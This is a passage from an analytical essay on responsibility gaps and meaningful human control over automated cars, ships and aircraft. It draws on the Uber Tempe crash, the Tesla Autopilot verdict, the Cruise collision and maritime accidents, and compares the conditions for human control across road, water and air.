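The first outcome is a responsibility gap. Matthias argued in 2004 that people deserve blame only for what they could to some extent predict and control, and that machines which learn weaken both. Santoni de Sio and colleagues adopt a later classification that distinguishes four gaps:

- **Culpability:** no one deserves blame for the harm.
- **Moral accountability:** the people involved cannot understand or explain what their system did.
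- **Public accountability:** officials cannot explain to the public a system for which they are responsible.
- **Active responsibility:** people cannot meet their obligations to prevent harm in the first place.

Some philosophers deny that such gaps exist, or that they matter or are new. Santoni de Sio and colleagues name Simpson and Müller (2016) and Tigard (2020) among them. One reason for doubt is that the law has long dealt with unpredictable things. In many places, a dog's owner must pay for a bite they had no reason to expect. Such a rule is a good way to decide who pays, but it helps less when a family wants to know whether somebody did wrong, because the owner may have done nothing wrong.

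In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called the second outcome a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's analogy, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the companies behind it. Leite Neves da Luz describes a similar problem, a capability gap, in which a ship's master has a duty but not the means to fulfil it. This gap can exist without any accident. He thinks the term describes the risk at sea more precisely than "responsibility gap" does, because the maritime code always names a master.

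These diagnoses call for different remedies. The law can name someone if no one is responsible, but if it has already named someone who could not act, a stricter duty makes matters worse. Excusing the remote assistant would be fair, but it would not keep the next ambulance from getting stuck. The company can close a capability gap only by hiring more assistants, building cars that need less help or ending its reliance on the assistant.

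### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to oversee the software and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

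| Time before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | Drives itself at about 45 miles an hour | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Is still looking down |
| 5.6 to 1.2 seconds | Changes the classification, including to a bicyclist, but never predicts her path correctly | Is still looking down |
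| 1.2 seconds | Determines that a collision is imminent but does not make an emergency stop | Is still looking down |
| About 1 second | Continues towards the pedestrian | Looks up |
| 0.02 seconds | Is travelling at 39 miles an hour | Begins to steer left |

Uber had designed the software not to brake hard when braking could soften a crash but not prevent it, and relied on the operator instead. But someone who needs 1.5 seconds to react cannot touch the brake in 1.2 seconds, so by then the operator had no effective means to intervene.

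She had the means a few seconds earlier. A car travelling at 45 miles an hour covers about 30 metres during a reaction time of 1.5 seconds and needs about 29 more to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared. Without braking, it would cover those 59 metres in about three seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It determined that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone distracted her throughout the trip.

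The investigators also criticised Uber at length. The company had deactivated the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Its managers could check recordings of operators but rarely did. They had also removed the second operator from each car. Fortune (2019) reports that they did so less than five months before the crash, and that Uber's test unit had no separate safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB called long periods of visual distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. The operator's lapse was therefore serious, but Uber should have expected it.

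Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The investigators found failings by the operator, the company, the state of Arizona and the pedestrian, but only the operator has been convicted. The case therefore fits a version of Elish's idea concerned with shares of blame, though not the simplest version, in which an innocent person is blamed for something they could not have prevented.

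### Half the understanding each

In *Gaps in the control of automated vehicles on roads*, Calvert, Mecacci and colleagues (2020) examined the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes: the fatal collision with a lorry in 2016, and a collision with a parked police car in California in 2018. They argue that if control means only operating the vehicle, no control was missing in any of these cases, because the software was driving and could pass control to the person at any time, whether or not the person was ready.

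On the Delft account, however, none of the cars was under meaningful human control. They failed the tracking condition because they did not brake for obstacles that anyone would want them to avoid. They failed the tracing condition because each party had only half of the understanding that the condition requires. The drivers should have known that others might blame them, but probably did not appreciate how badly people monitor a machine. The manufacturers knew that their cars needed a watchful human, but used disclaimers to protect themselves from blame. Calvert and colleagues suggest that the authorities that approve vehicles might also have to answer for them.

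Their analysis explains well how someone can have a duty without the ability to fulfil it. A company can assign responsibility to a driver in a manual, but doing so doesn't lengthen the driver's attention span.

The conclusion extends to all cars at SAE Levels 1 to 3, including those with ordinary adaptive cruise control. Three crashes cannot support so broad a conclusion, especially as there was no official report on the third crash. A company's disclaimer also shows what its lawyers wanted to avoid, but its engineers may still have felt responsible. Calvert and colleagues used the preliminary report on the Tempe crash. The final report makes it harder to say that the operator was unable to intervene, and it is more accurate to say that Uber should not have counted on her to do so.

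### A jury divides the fault

In April 2019, a man was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance on. He dropped his phone and reached down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025, a federal jury found the driver 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). The driver had settled separately and was not a defendant. Tesla owed only its own share of the compensation, about $43 million out of roughly $130 million, but the jury also ordered it to pay $200 million in punitive damages. The $243 million total is therefore a misleading guide to how the jury divided the fault.

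The victims' side argued that the car should have blocked Autopilot on that kind of road, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside the lane, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026). They also argued that Tesla had misled the driver about how safe Autopilot was. The judge's pretrial opinion mentions a 2016 video, quoted in Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". The footage later turned out to be staged. The video describes a person who has control in name only, though it cannot show what this driver believed three years later.

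In its motion against the verdict, Tesla (2025) blamed the driver alone. He was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and admitted he would not have crashed if he had been paying attention. Tesla said no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019.

This driver had the means to carry out a clear duty, unlike a ship's master whose data link has failed. His brake worked and there was a stop sign ahead of him. The dispute is whether Tesla's design and marketing encouraged him not to use those means. Two of the three missing features were feasible, because General Motors already sold a Cadillac whose system worked only on mapped motorways and used a camera to monitor the driver. It is less certain that they would have prevented this crash. An alert might not have made him lift his foot from the accelerator. Blocking Autopilot on that road would have removed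 his reason to trust it there, but he might still have reached for his dropped phone, as people do in ordinary cars.

The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the collision, not a defect (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side filed its answer in September 2026 (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The appeal was pending that autumn, so the division of fault was not yet final.

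### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but struck her too. Its software misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, so the taxi began to pull over, as it was supposed to do after a crash, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

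Nobody was in the driver's seat to blame, and no remote assistant could have understood the situation and stopped the car in those few seconds. Part of the harm came from the car's attempt to reach a fallback state, which is meant to keep people safe without human help.

The car's records showed the dragging clearly. Cruise later hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how it had dealt with the authorities. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than a hundred employees knew about the dragging before a meeting with California's Department of Motor Vehicles the day after the crash. At meetings with officials, staff played a video without pointing out what happened after the first impact. Internet problems interrupted some of the showings. Cruise also left the dragging out of a written report to the federal road safety regulator.

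California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks after the crash. In 2024, the company agreed to pay the federal regulator a $1.5 million penalty. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

This was a gap in public accountability. The data were good enough to explain what the car had done, but the people who had that explanation did not give it to officials. The opacity of the software therefore did not cause the gap, and recording more data would not have closed it.

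### Crews who took the blame

One of Elish's main examples was Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft, which fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Elish argued that much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes and neglected how automation had shaped their skills and the information they had.

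The 737 MAX crashes are a clearer example of a duty without the means, because the crews had to counter software that Boeing had left out of their manual. In a 2021 settlement with American prosecutors, Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion. Prosecutors also charged a former Boeing technical pilot with deceiving the regulator about the software, but a jury acquitted him in 2022. The settlement placed some of the blame on the company but did not identify an individual at fault.

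The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Massachusetts in 1995, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite navigation antenna had come loose some 34 hours earlier, and the autopilot had been steering by an estimated position ever since. The officers had other instruments and missed several signs that something was wrong. American investigators cited the officers' overreliance on the automation, but also the company's poor training and the bridge system's poor design.

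The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. The crew believed they had lost steering, but they had unintentionally moved it to another console on a touchscreen system that they did not properly understand. The investigators attributed the collision to the US Navy's inadequate oversight, which had led to insufficient training and poor procedures. The Navy nevertheless charged the commander and the chief petty officer responsible for training on the system, and both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. The commander had much more power to improve the training than the sailors at the controls did, but neither he nor the chief petty officer had chosen the equipment.

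Both ships had full crews, so their cases do not show how a court would treat a master ashore who loses contact with a ship.

### What immunity, liability, command and logs can repair

Immunity for the user prevents a moral crumple zone, but it leaves a responsibility gap unless someone else takes over the responsibility. Britain's law avoids this gap by pairing the immunity with an authorised company that answers for the driving. Such immunity protects people who have little left to do, so it would not have helped the operator in Tempe or the driver in Florida, who both still had the dull and difficult duty of watching the road. Giving supervising drivers full immunity would be a mistake, since it would remove one of their reasons to pay attention. Dividing the fault, as the Florida jury did, suits these cases better.

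Making companies liable puts the cost on those who can change the design. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups call this an "innovation tax" that will deter companies from offering safety features. They point out that a car which brakes for hazards outside its lane may also brake for hazards that do not exist, and cause a crash behind it. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both sides have an interest in the outcome. The point about false braking is fair, but it does not apply to a camera that watches the driver or a limit on where Autopilot works.

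Florida law judges a design by what was known when the company made the product, so the UN's current requirement that driver-assistance systems check the driver's eyes does not prove that the 2019 Tesla was defective. Legislators may also change who pays. Electrek reports that a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems failed in a Florida Senate committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

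Keeping the master responsible in every mode of operation gives investigators, coastguards and other ships one person to deal with, which is useful even when the master cannot intervene. This arrangement becomes unfair if people treat command as proof of fault. The maritime code does not settle liability, but Leite Neves da Luz expects practice under it to influence what authorities and the industry regard as reasonable. A court might then judge a master against the code's provision that people should be able to take over within a time that minimises risk, even if a lost link had made takeover impossible. It would be fairer to ask first whether the master had enough time and a working link, and if not, who had approved a voyage that depended on them.

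Mandatory logs help with all of these remedies, because nobody can divide fault fairly without knowing what happened. But the company usually holds the data. In the Florida case, Tesla said it did not have certain crash data, but an expert for the victims later recovered it. Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million* reports that Tesla called this a mistake, and Tesla's motion notes that the judge found no bad faith. Even an honest mistake like this can leave a family without the evidence it needs. Official investigations do not fully make up for this, because American law bars NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Regulators and victims therefore need direct access to the original data.

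Investigators who rely on logs can also focus on the wrong people. In Tempe, a camera recorded where the operator was looking from second to second, but not the decision to remove the second operator. If companies had to record who approved cutting staff, limiting braking and disabling safety systems, investigators could examine those decisions as closely as an operator's eye movements.

### What each view of control would accept

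People who want the person in charge to be able to step in can accept that a ship's master keeps responsibility, provided the master has the means to exercise it. They would hold the Tempe operator partly responsible, because she would have had time to act if she had been watching, and Uber as well, because it had made her job harder and rarely checked that she was doing it. They could accept immunity for a user only if it meant admitting that the user is not in control, and they would want to know who is.

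On the Delft account, holding the company liable is not enough, because tracing has to lead to a person. In the Tempe crash, it would be better to start with the manager who decided that one operator was enough than with the operator's last six seconds. If that manager did not know how quickly people stop paying attention, the next step is to ask who should have told them. The operator can also share the responsibility under this account.

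Those who want safety to depend on the machine would accept immunity for the user and full liability for the company. In their view, Uber's basic mistake was to let a pedestrian's life depend on someone looking up in time. They could accept making a ship's master responsible for deciding whether to sail, but not making the master's intervention the only protection against a collision. The Cruise case is difficult for them because their approach depends on regulators withdrawing dangerous vehicles, and the regulators first learned about this one from a company with a strong reason to keep it on the road.

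## Whether one set of conditions can serve road, water and air

Aircrew, ships' officers and drivers have all trusted automation that was failing them. In 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 ran off the end of a runway in New York after its crew relied on a faulty automatic throttle. In 1995, the officers of the *Royal Majesty* trusted an autopilot that had lost its satellite position, and in 2016 a Tesla driver trusted software that did not recognise a lorry. If people have the same weaknesses in every mode of transport, one set of conditions for human control might serve them all. The main reason for doubt is that cars, ships and aircraft differ greatly in how much time there is to react, who operates them and what happens when they stop.

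### The same weaknesses in different vehicles

In *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation*, Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues (2020) reviewed 74 studies to find out which findings could transfer between road, air, sea and rail transport. The studies covered trust in automation, situational awareness, takeovers, and experience and training. They counted a finding as transferable if studies of at least two modes agreed on it, or if many studies of one mode supported it and there was no obvious reason to expect a different result in the others.

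Some findings held in every mode of transport with enough research to compare. Distraction reduced situational awareness in cars, on ships and in aircraft, and training helped people to recognise failures. In a driving simulator experiment with 28 experienced drivers, 40 per cent of those who had never encountered a collision warning system crashed, compared with 20 per cent of those who had read about the system and none of those who had also practised with it. In a ship simulator, five out of six trained deck officers recognised a subtle autopilot failure, compared with one out of six untrained officers.

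Aviation research found that pilots responded well to emergencies that unfolded as they had in training, but poorly when similar events took them by surprise. Shipping companies could apply this lesson to their own training now, instead of learning it from their own accidents.

Of the 74 studies in the review by Papadimitriou and colleagues, 41 concerned roads and 21 aviation, but only nine concerned ships and three trains. They judge that the dangers of overreliance apply to every mode, yet the one ship experiment on trust in their review found no such effect, and the officer who trusted the autopilot most was the quickest to notice that it had failed. This single small experiment does not outweigh accidents like that of the *Royal Majesty*, but the claim that overreliance is dangerous on ships depends largely on research into drivers and pilots.

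Accident and project histories suggest that organisations share a weakness in how they design these systems. *Improving Safety by Learning from Automation in Transport Systems*, by Hoem, Johnsen and colleagues, draws on road, sea, rail and air projects, many of them Norwegian. It found that developers often automate as much as they can and consider the human operator late, as a backup for whatever the technology cannot do. In one driverless ferry project, a small-scale version ran into the harbour when its positioning system failed during early tests. At the start of 2021, the project still had no settled plan for who would operate the ferry or how they would intervene in an emergency.

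Even simple automation in a controlled place needs people. At St Olav's Hospital in Trondheim, 21 automated vehicles carry goods along fixed routes at about 2 kilometres an hour, and staff in a control centre can intervene or walk to a vehicle that is stuck. The vehicles still have 100 to 130 minor incidents a year, mostly because someone has left an object in the way.

Designers do not automatically apply lessons already learned, even within one transport mode. Hoem and colleagues cite a 2013 study of large American drones, which had 50 to 100 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours, compared with about one for aircraft with a pilot aboard. Poorly designed ground control stations were among the leading causes, although aviation had decades of experience in designing cockpits. The figures are old and drones have probably improved, but designers of remote operations centres for ships could easily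 repeat the mistake.

A shared vocabulary can also hide disagreements. Hoem and colleagues want designers in every transport mode to use the Delft conditions of tracking and tracing. They interpret tracking as a barrier against accidents that works because a person can always intervene. But under the Delft account, a driverless shuttle in its own lane can satisfy the tracking condition even if nobody can intervene. Two regulators could therefore both require tracking but approve quite different vehicles.

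### Sharing rules and sharing tests

*Autonomous inland shipping* (Orzechowski, 2025) examined whether rules from other transport modes could help barges on rivers and canals, which so far sail autonomously only under temporary exemptions. Orzechowski took problems that earlier research had identified for these vessels and looked for answers in European drone rules, German road law, rules for driverless trains and trams, and guidelines for autonomous ships.

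Several requirements recur across these rules. The vehicle must detect its own faults and reach a fallback state, someone must supervise it, and it must usually be at least as safe as a conventional vehicle. Orzechowski favours rules that set clear goals and let companies choose the technology to meet them.

One German road rule could apply to barges almost unchanged. After a driverless car enters a fallback state, its technical supervisor must find and document the cause before letting it continue. A barge that has stopped because its radar failed should not set off again until a supervisor ashore has done the same.

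Other duties fall on different parties depending on the transport mode. Under the European drone rules, the company operating a drone must ensure that its remote pilot is competent. Under UN guidance, the manufacturer of an automated car should provide training for dealers and consumers. The difference makes sense because a drone company employs its pilots and can stop them from working, while a carmaker has no such power over its customers.

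Orzechowski assumes that autonomous vehicles raise similar or identical problems whatever their surroundings. Similar wording in the rules does not prove this, because a tram can reach a safe state by braking, while a barge in a strong current may not be able to. The ship rules she used were trial guidelines and industry codes, because the IMO had not yet adopted its own code. These documents differ on whether an operator must monitor the ship at all times.

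Sharing a testing method may be easier than sharing rules. WMG, the University of Warwick's engineering and manufacturing department, proposes a common method for vehicles on land, at sea and in the air in *Cross-Domain Safety Assurance for Automated Transport Systems* (2023). The proposal grew out of a meeting of about 100 people in March 2022 and a series of working parties with regulators, developers and potential users.

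The proposal compares a vehicle's operational design domain with its "target operational domain", the conditions in the place where a company wants to use it. The company needs a "system safety case" to show that the vehicle is safe within its design domain, and an "operational safety case" for each place. Suppose engineers have tested a small ferry among ships and buoys in waves of up to one metre. If a city wants to use it in a calm harbour full of kayaks that its sensors may miss, the system safety case still holds but the operational one fails. The same reasoning would apply to a car designed for dry roads or a drone designed for light winds.

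Regulators would also audit how companies develop their vehicles and check whether the people who build and approve them have the right skills. Each transport mode would keep its own traffic rules, but they would be written in a form that software can follow. The other modes would not always learn from aviation, which has long used simulators to train pilots but has used them much less to show that automated systems are safe.

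The proposal came from discussion rather than trials on actual vehicles. For human control, its biggest omission is the supervisor, whom an operational design domain usually doesn't cover. Companies could add conditions that the supervisor must meet. A ship's domain might require, for example, that its operator watch no more than two other ships and have been on duty for less than four hours. The ship would then be outside its domain if the operator was overloaded or tired, just as it can be in thick fog.

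### Why the same condition demands different things

Stopping distance affects what information a person needs as well as how much time they have. A car braking hard from motorway speed can stop in about 75 metres. IMO's manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship 15 times its length to stop with its engines full astern, which is 3 kilometres for a 200-metre ship. A driver can often brake for something already visible on the road, but a ship's officer has to act on a prediction of where other vessels will be in several minutes.

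Traffic density changes the supervisor's workload. Papadimitriou and colleagues note that roads usually have many users close together, while other transport modes have few except near ports and terminals. Density also varies within each mode. A ship entering a busy port may need closer supervision than a car on an empty motorway, so a single number for all ships and another for all cars would be too crude.

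Professional training lets regulators expect more of pilots and ships' officers than of motorists. Papadimitriou and colleagues doubted that training car drivers to the same standard would be feasible, because of the time and cost. They also concluded that aviation's lessons about teamwork do not apply to cars, which have only one driver. That was reasonable in 2020, but driverless taxi companies now employ teams of remote assistants, who could learn from how airline crews share work and check each other's decisions.

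Traffic control gives a pilot help that a driver does not have. Controllers keep aircraft apart and can clear the airspace around one in trouble. Traffic services for ships mainly operate near ports and in busy straits, and the master usually still decides how to manoeuvre. On the road, signals and signs regulate traffic, but no controller keeps individual cars apart. Hoem and colleagues suggest control centres that would help people and automated vehicles track what is happening on the roads and at sea. Such centres are more plausible for ships than for cars because there are far more cars.

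Under international law, no single body could set the same requirements for road vehicles, ships and aircraft. Aviation standards bind states unless they give notice that their own rules differ, the code for autonomous ships is voluntary, and national traffic law still determines much of what drivers must do. Regulators could agree on common principles, but each would have to turn them into rules through its own procedures.

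### What a vehicle can do when nobody responds

The most important physical difference is what each vehicle can do if it needs help and gets no answer. A car can usually stop. Braking to a stop from 50 kilometres an hour at 4 metres per second squared takes about 3.5 seconds, after which a remote assistant may have several minutes to work out what is wrong.

Stopping can still cause harm. Hoem and colleagues describe Norwegian trials of automated shuttle buses that averaged about 15 kilometres an hour. The risk assessments listed passenger falls during sudden stops as a main danger, and the buses stopped abruptly when cyclists passed close by. No injuries were reported, but each bus had an operator aboard and carried no more than six passengers. A stopped vehicle can also hold up others. Singapore put staff back on most of its driverless metro trains in 2018 because they could assess a fault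 at once and, if necessary, use their train to push a disabled one out of the way.

A ship has more choices, but they depend on where it is. The guidelines that Orzechowski compared list options including holding position, moving to a calmer or deeper area and switching off the engines. A ship can hold position only if it has power and suitable equipment. Anchoring needs less power but works only in some waters. If a ship must let out a length of chain at least three times the depth, 300 metres of chain allows it to anchor in water no deeper than 100 metres. Moving to deeper water therefore reduces the danger of running aground but may prevent the ship from anchoring.

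Suppose this ship loses its engines 6 nautical miles from a rocky coast and drifts towards it at 2 knots. It will reach the rocks in three hours. If the water is too deep for anchoring until the last nautical mile, the ship can anchor only in the last half hour, and the anchor may not hold. A tug that arrives within two hours can prevent an accident, but four hours is too late. Before the ship enters that stretch of coast, the company should know whether a tug could reach it in time.

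An aircraft has to keep flying until it lands. An airliner can circle while its crew deals with a fault, but only as long as the fuel lasts, and international rules require jets to plan to land with at least 30 minutes of fuel left. If its engines fail at 35,000 feet, an airliner that glides 17 metres forward for every metre it descends can cover about 180 kilometres, and a person or an automated system has to fly it the whole way.

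For an airliner, the fallback state is a successful landing, which is one of the hardest parts of the flight. A car that cannot handle a junction can stop and leave the decision to a person, but an aircraft without a capable pilot has to land itself before it is safe. Garmin's Autoland shows that this is possible for some small aircraft, but not that an airliner could do it after any likely failure.

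Small drones are an exception because they can land in many more places. Some are also light enough that a fall is unlikely to kill anyone. Hoem and colleagues cite estimates by the European aviation agency that a falling drone that hits a person has a 1 per cent chance of killing them if it weighs 250 grams, but a 50 per cent chance if it weighs 600 grams. Coming down immediately may therefore be acceptable for a 250-gram drone over a park, but not for a 600-gram drone over a crowd.

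One test can cover all these cases, which is whether the vehicle can stay safe until help arrives. A taxi beside a quiet kerb may pass easily, but one stopped on a level crossing may fail within a minute. The drifting ship passes if the tug is two hours away. Nobody can board an airliner in flight to help, so it passes only if someone aboard, a remote pilot with a working link or the aircraft's own systems can land it before the fuel runs out.

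### The six conditions side by side

The entries in this table come from some of the main rules for each transport mode. They do not apply to every vehicle.

| Condition | Road | Water | Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | A request to take over that the user can perceive | Understandable outputs and the state of the data link | Clear information that suits the urgency of the task |
| Time | Usually at least 10 seconds at Level 3 | "Ample time", with no figure | Enough for the task, with no general figure |
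| Means | Steering or braking at Level 3; possibly none at Level 4 | A simple, immediate and independent override | A quick-disconnect control for each pilot |
| Fitness | A driving licence and signs of being awake | Seafarers' qualifications and remote training | A pilot's licence and regular simulator training |
| Assigned responsibility | Driver, supervisor or company, depending on the system and country | One human master at a time | One pilot in command |
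| Record | Activations, requests, takeovers and emergency manoeuvres | A full operating record, kept for at least 30 days | Crash-protected data and sound recordings in large aeroplanes |

Physics explains why a ship's officer usually has longer to respond than a driver, but not why the road rules give a figure and the ship code does not. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers, and Papadimitriou and colleagues found that only the road sector had clear measures of how quickly and how well people take over. They were surprised to find none in aviation, given its long experience with automation.

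The differences in fitness are mainly historical. Airlines and shipping companies employ professionals and can send them for training, while states license millions of private motorists and rarely retest them. Drivers often have the least time to respond, so they most need practice in takeovers, and neither physics nor evidence supports giving them less. The collision warning experiment involved only a few drivers, but it suggests that even a short session with a new system could help.

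History also explains most of the difference in who bears responsibility. Masters and pilots gained their authority because they were far from their employers and had to make urgent decisions for everyone aboard. Private drivers have never commanded a crew, so road law can more easily transfer responsibility to a company when nobody is driving. The traditional reason for having a master is weaker when the master works in the company's operations centre, but someone must still be able to settle a disagreement quickly when two ships are on a collision course.

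### Which conditions transfer

The conditions on assigned responsibility and records can apply unchanged to road, water and air. In every mode, people need to know who is in charge, even if the law chooses a person in one case and a company in another. Investigators need to reconstruct what both people and software did. Retention periods may vary, but after 30 days a near miss at sea is as worth studying as one on the road or in the air. WMG at the University of Warwick recommends that road and sea transport adopt aviation's practice of sharing information about near misses through a regulator or independent body.

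The same information requirement also applies to road, water and air, although the displays will differ. A person supervising a taxi, a ship or a drone needs to know what it is doing, what it will do next, who has control and how old the displayed information is.

The conditions on time and fitness need different numbers for each kind of operation, and these should depend on the task and the place as well as the transport mode. The same ship may need one set for open water and another for a harbour. Fitness also includes recent practice, so a company that expects faster responses should have to show that its operators have rehearsed them.

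No single means of intervention suits road vehicles, ships and aircraft alike. A stop button makes sense in a slow shuttle but is useless in an airliner in flight. An immediate override suits a trained officer on a ship's bridge better than a panicking passenger in a driverless car. The only requirement for intervention that can apply to all three is that someone or something be able to bring the vehicle to a safer state in time.

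A common list of conditions can help regulators see what a particular rule leaves out. For instance, a flag state that compared the ship code with the road rules would notice that the ship code lacks a figure that the road rules give. Critics could object that conditions this general are too vague to constrain anyone. That would be true if regulators copied only the words, as the phrase "ample time" shows.
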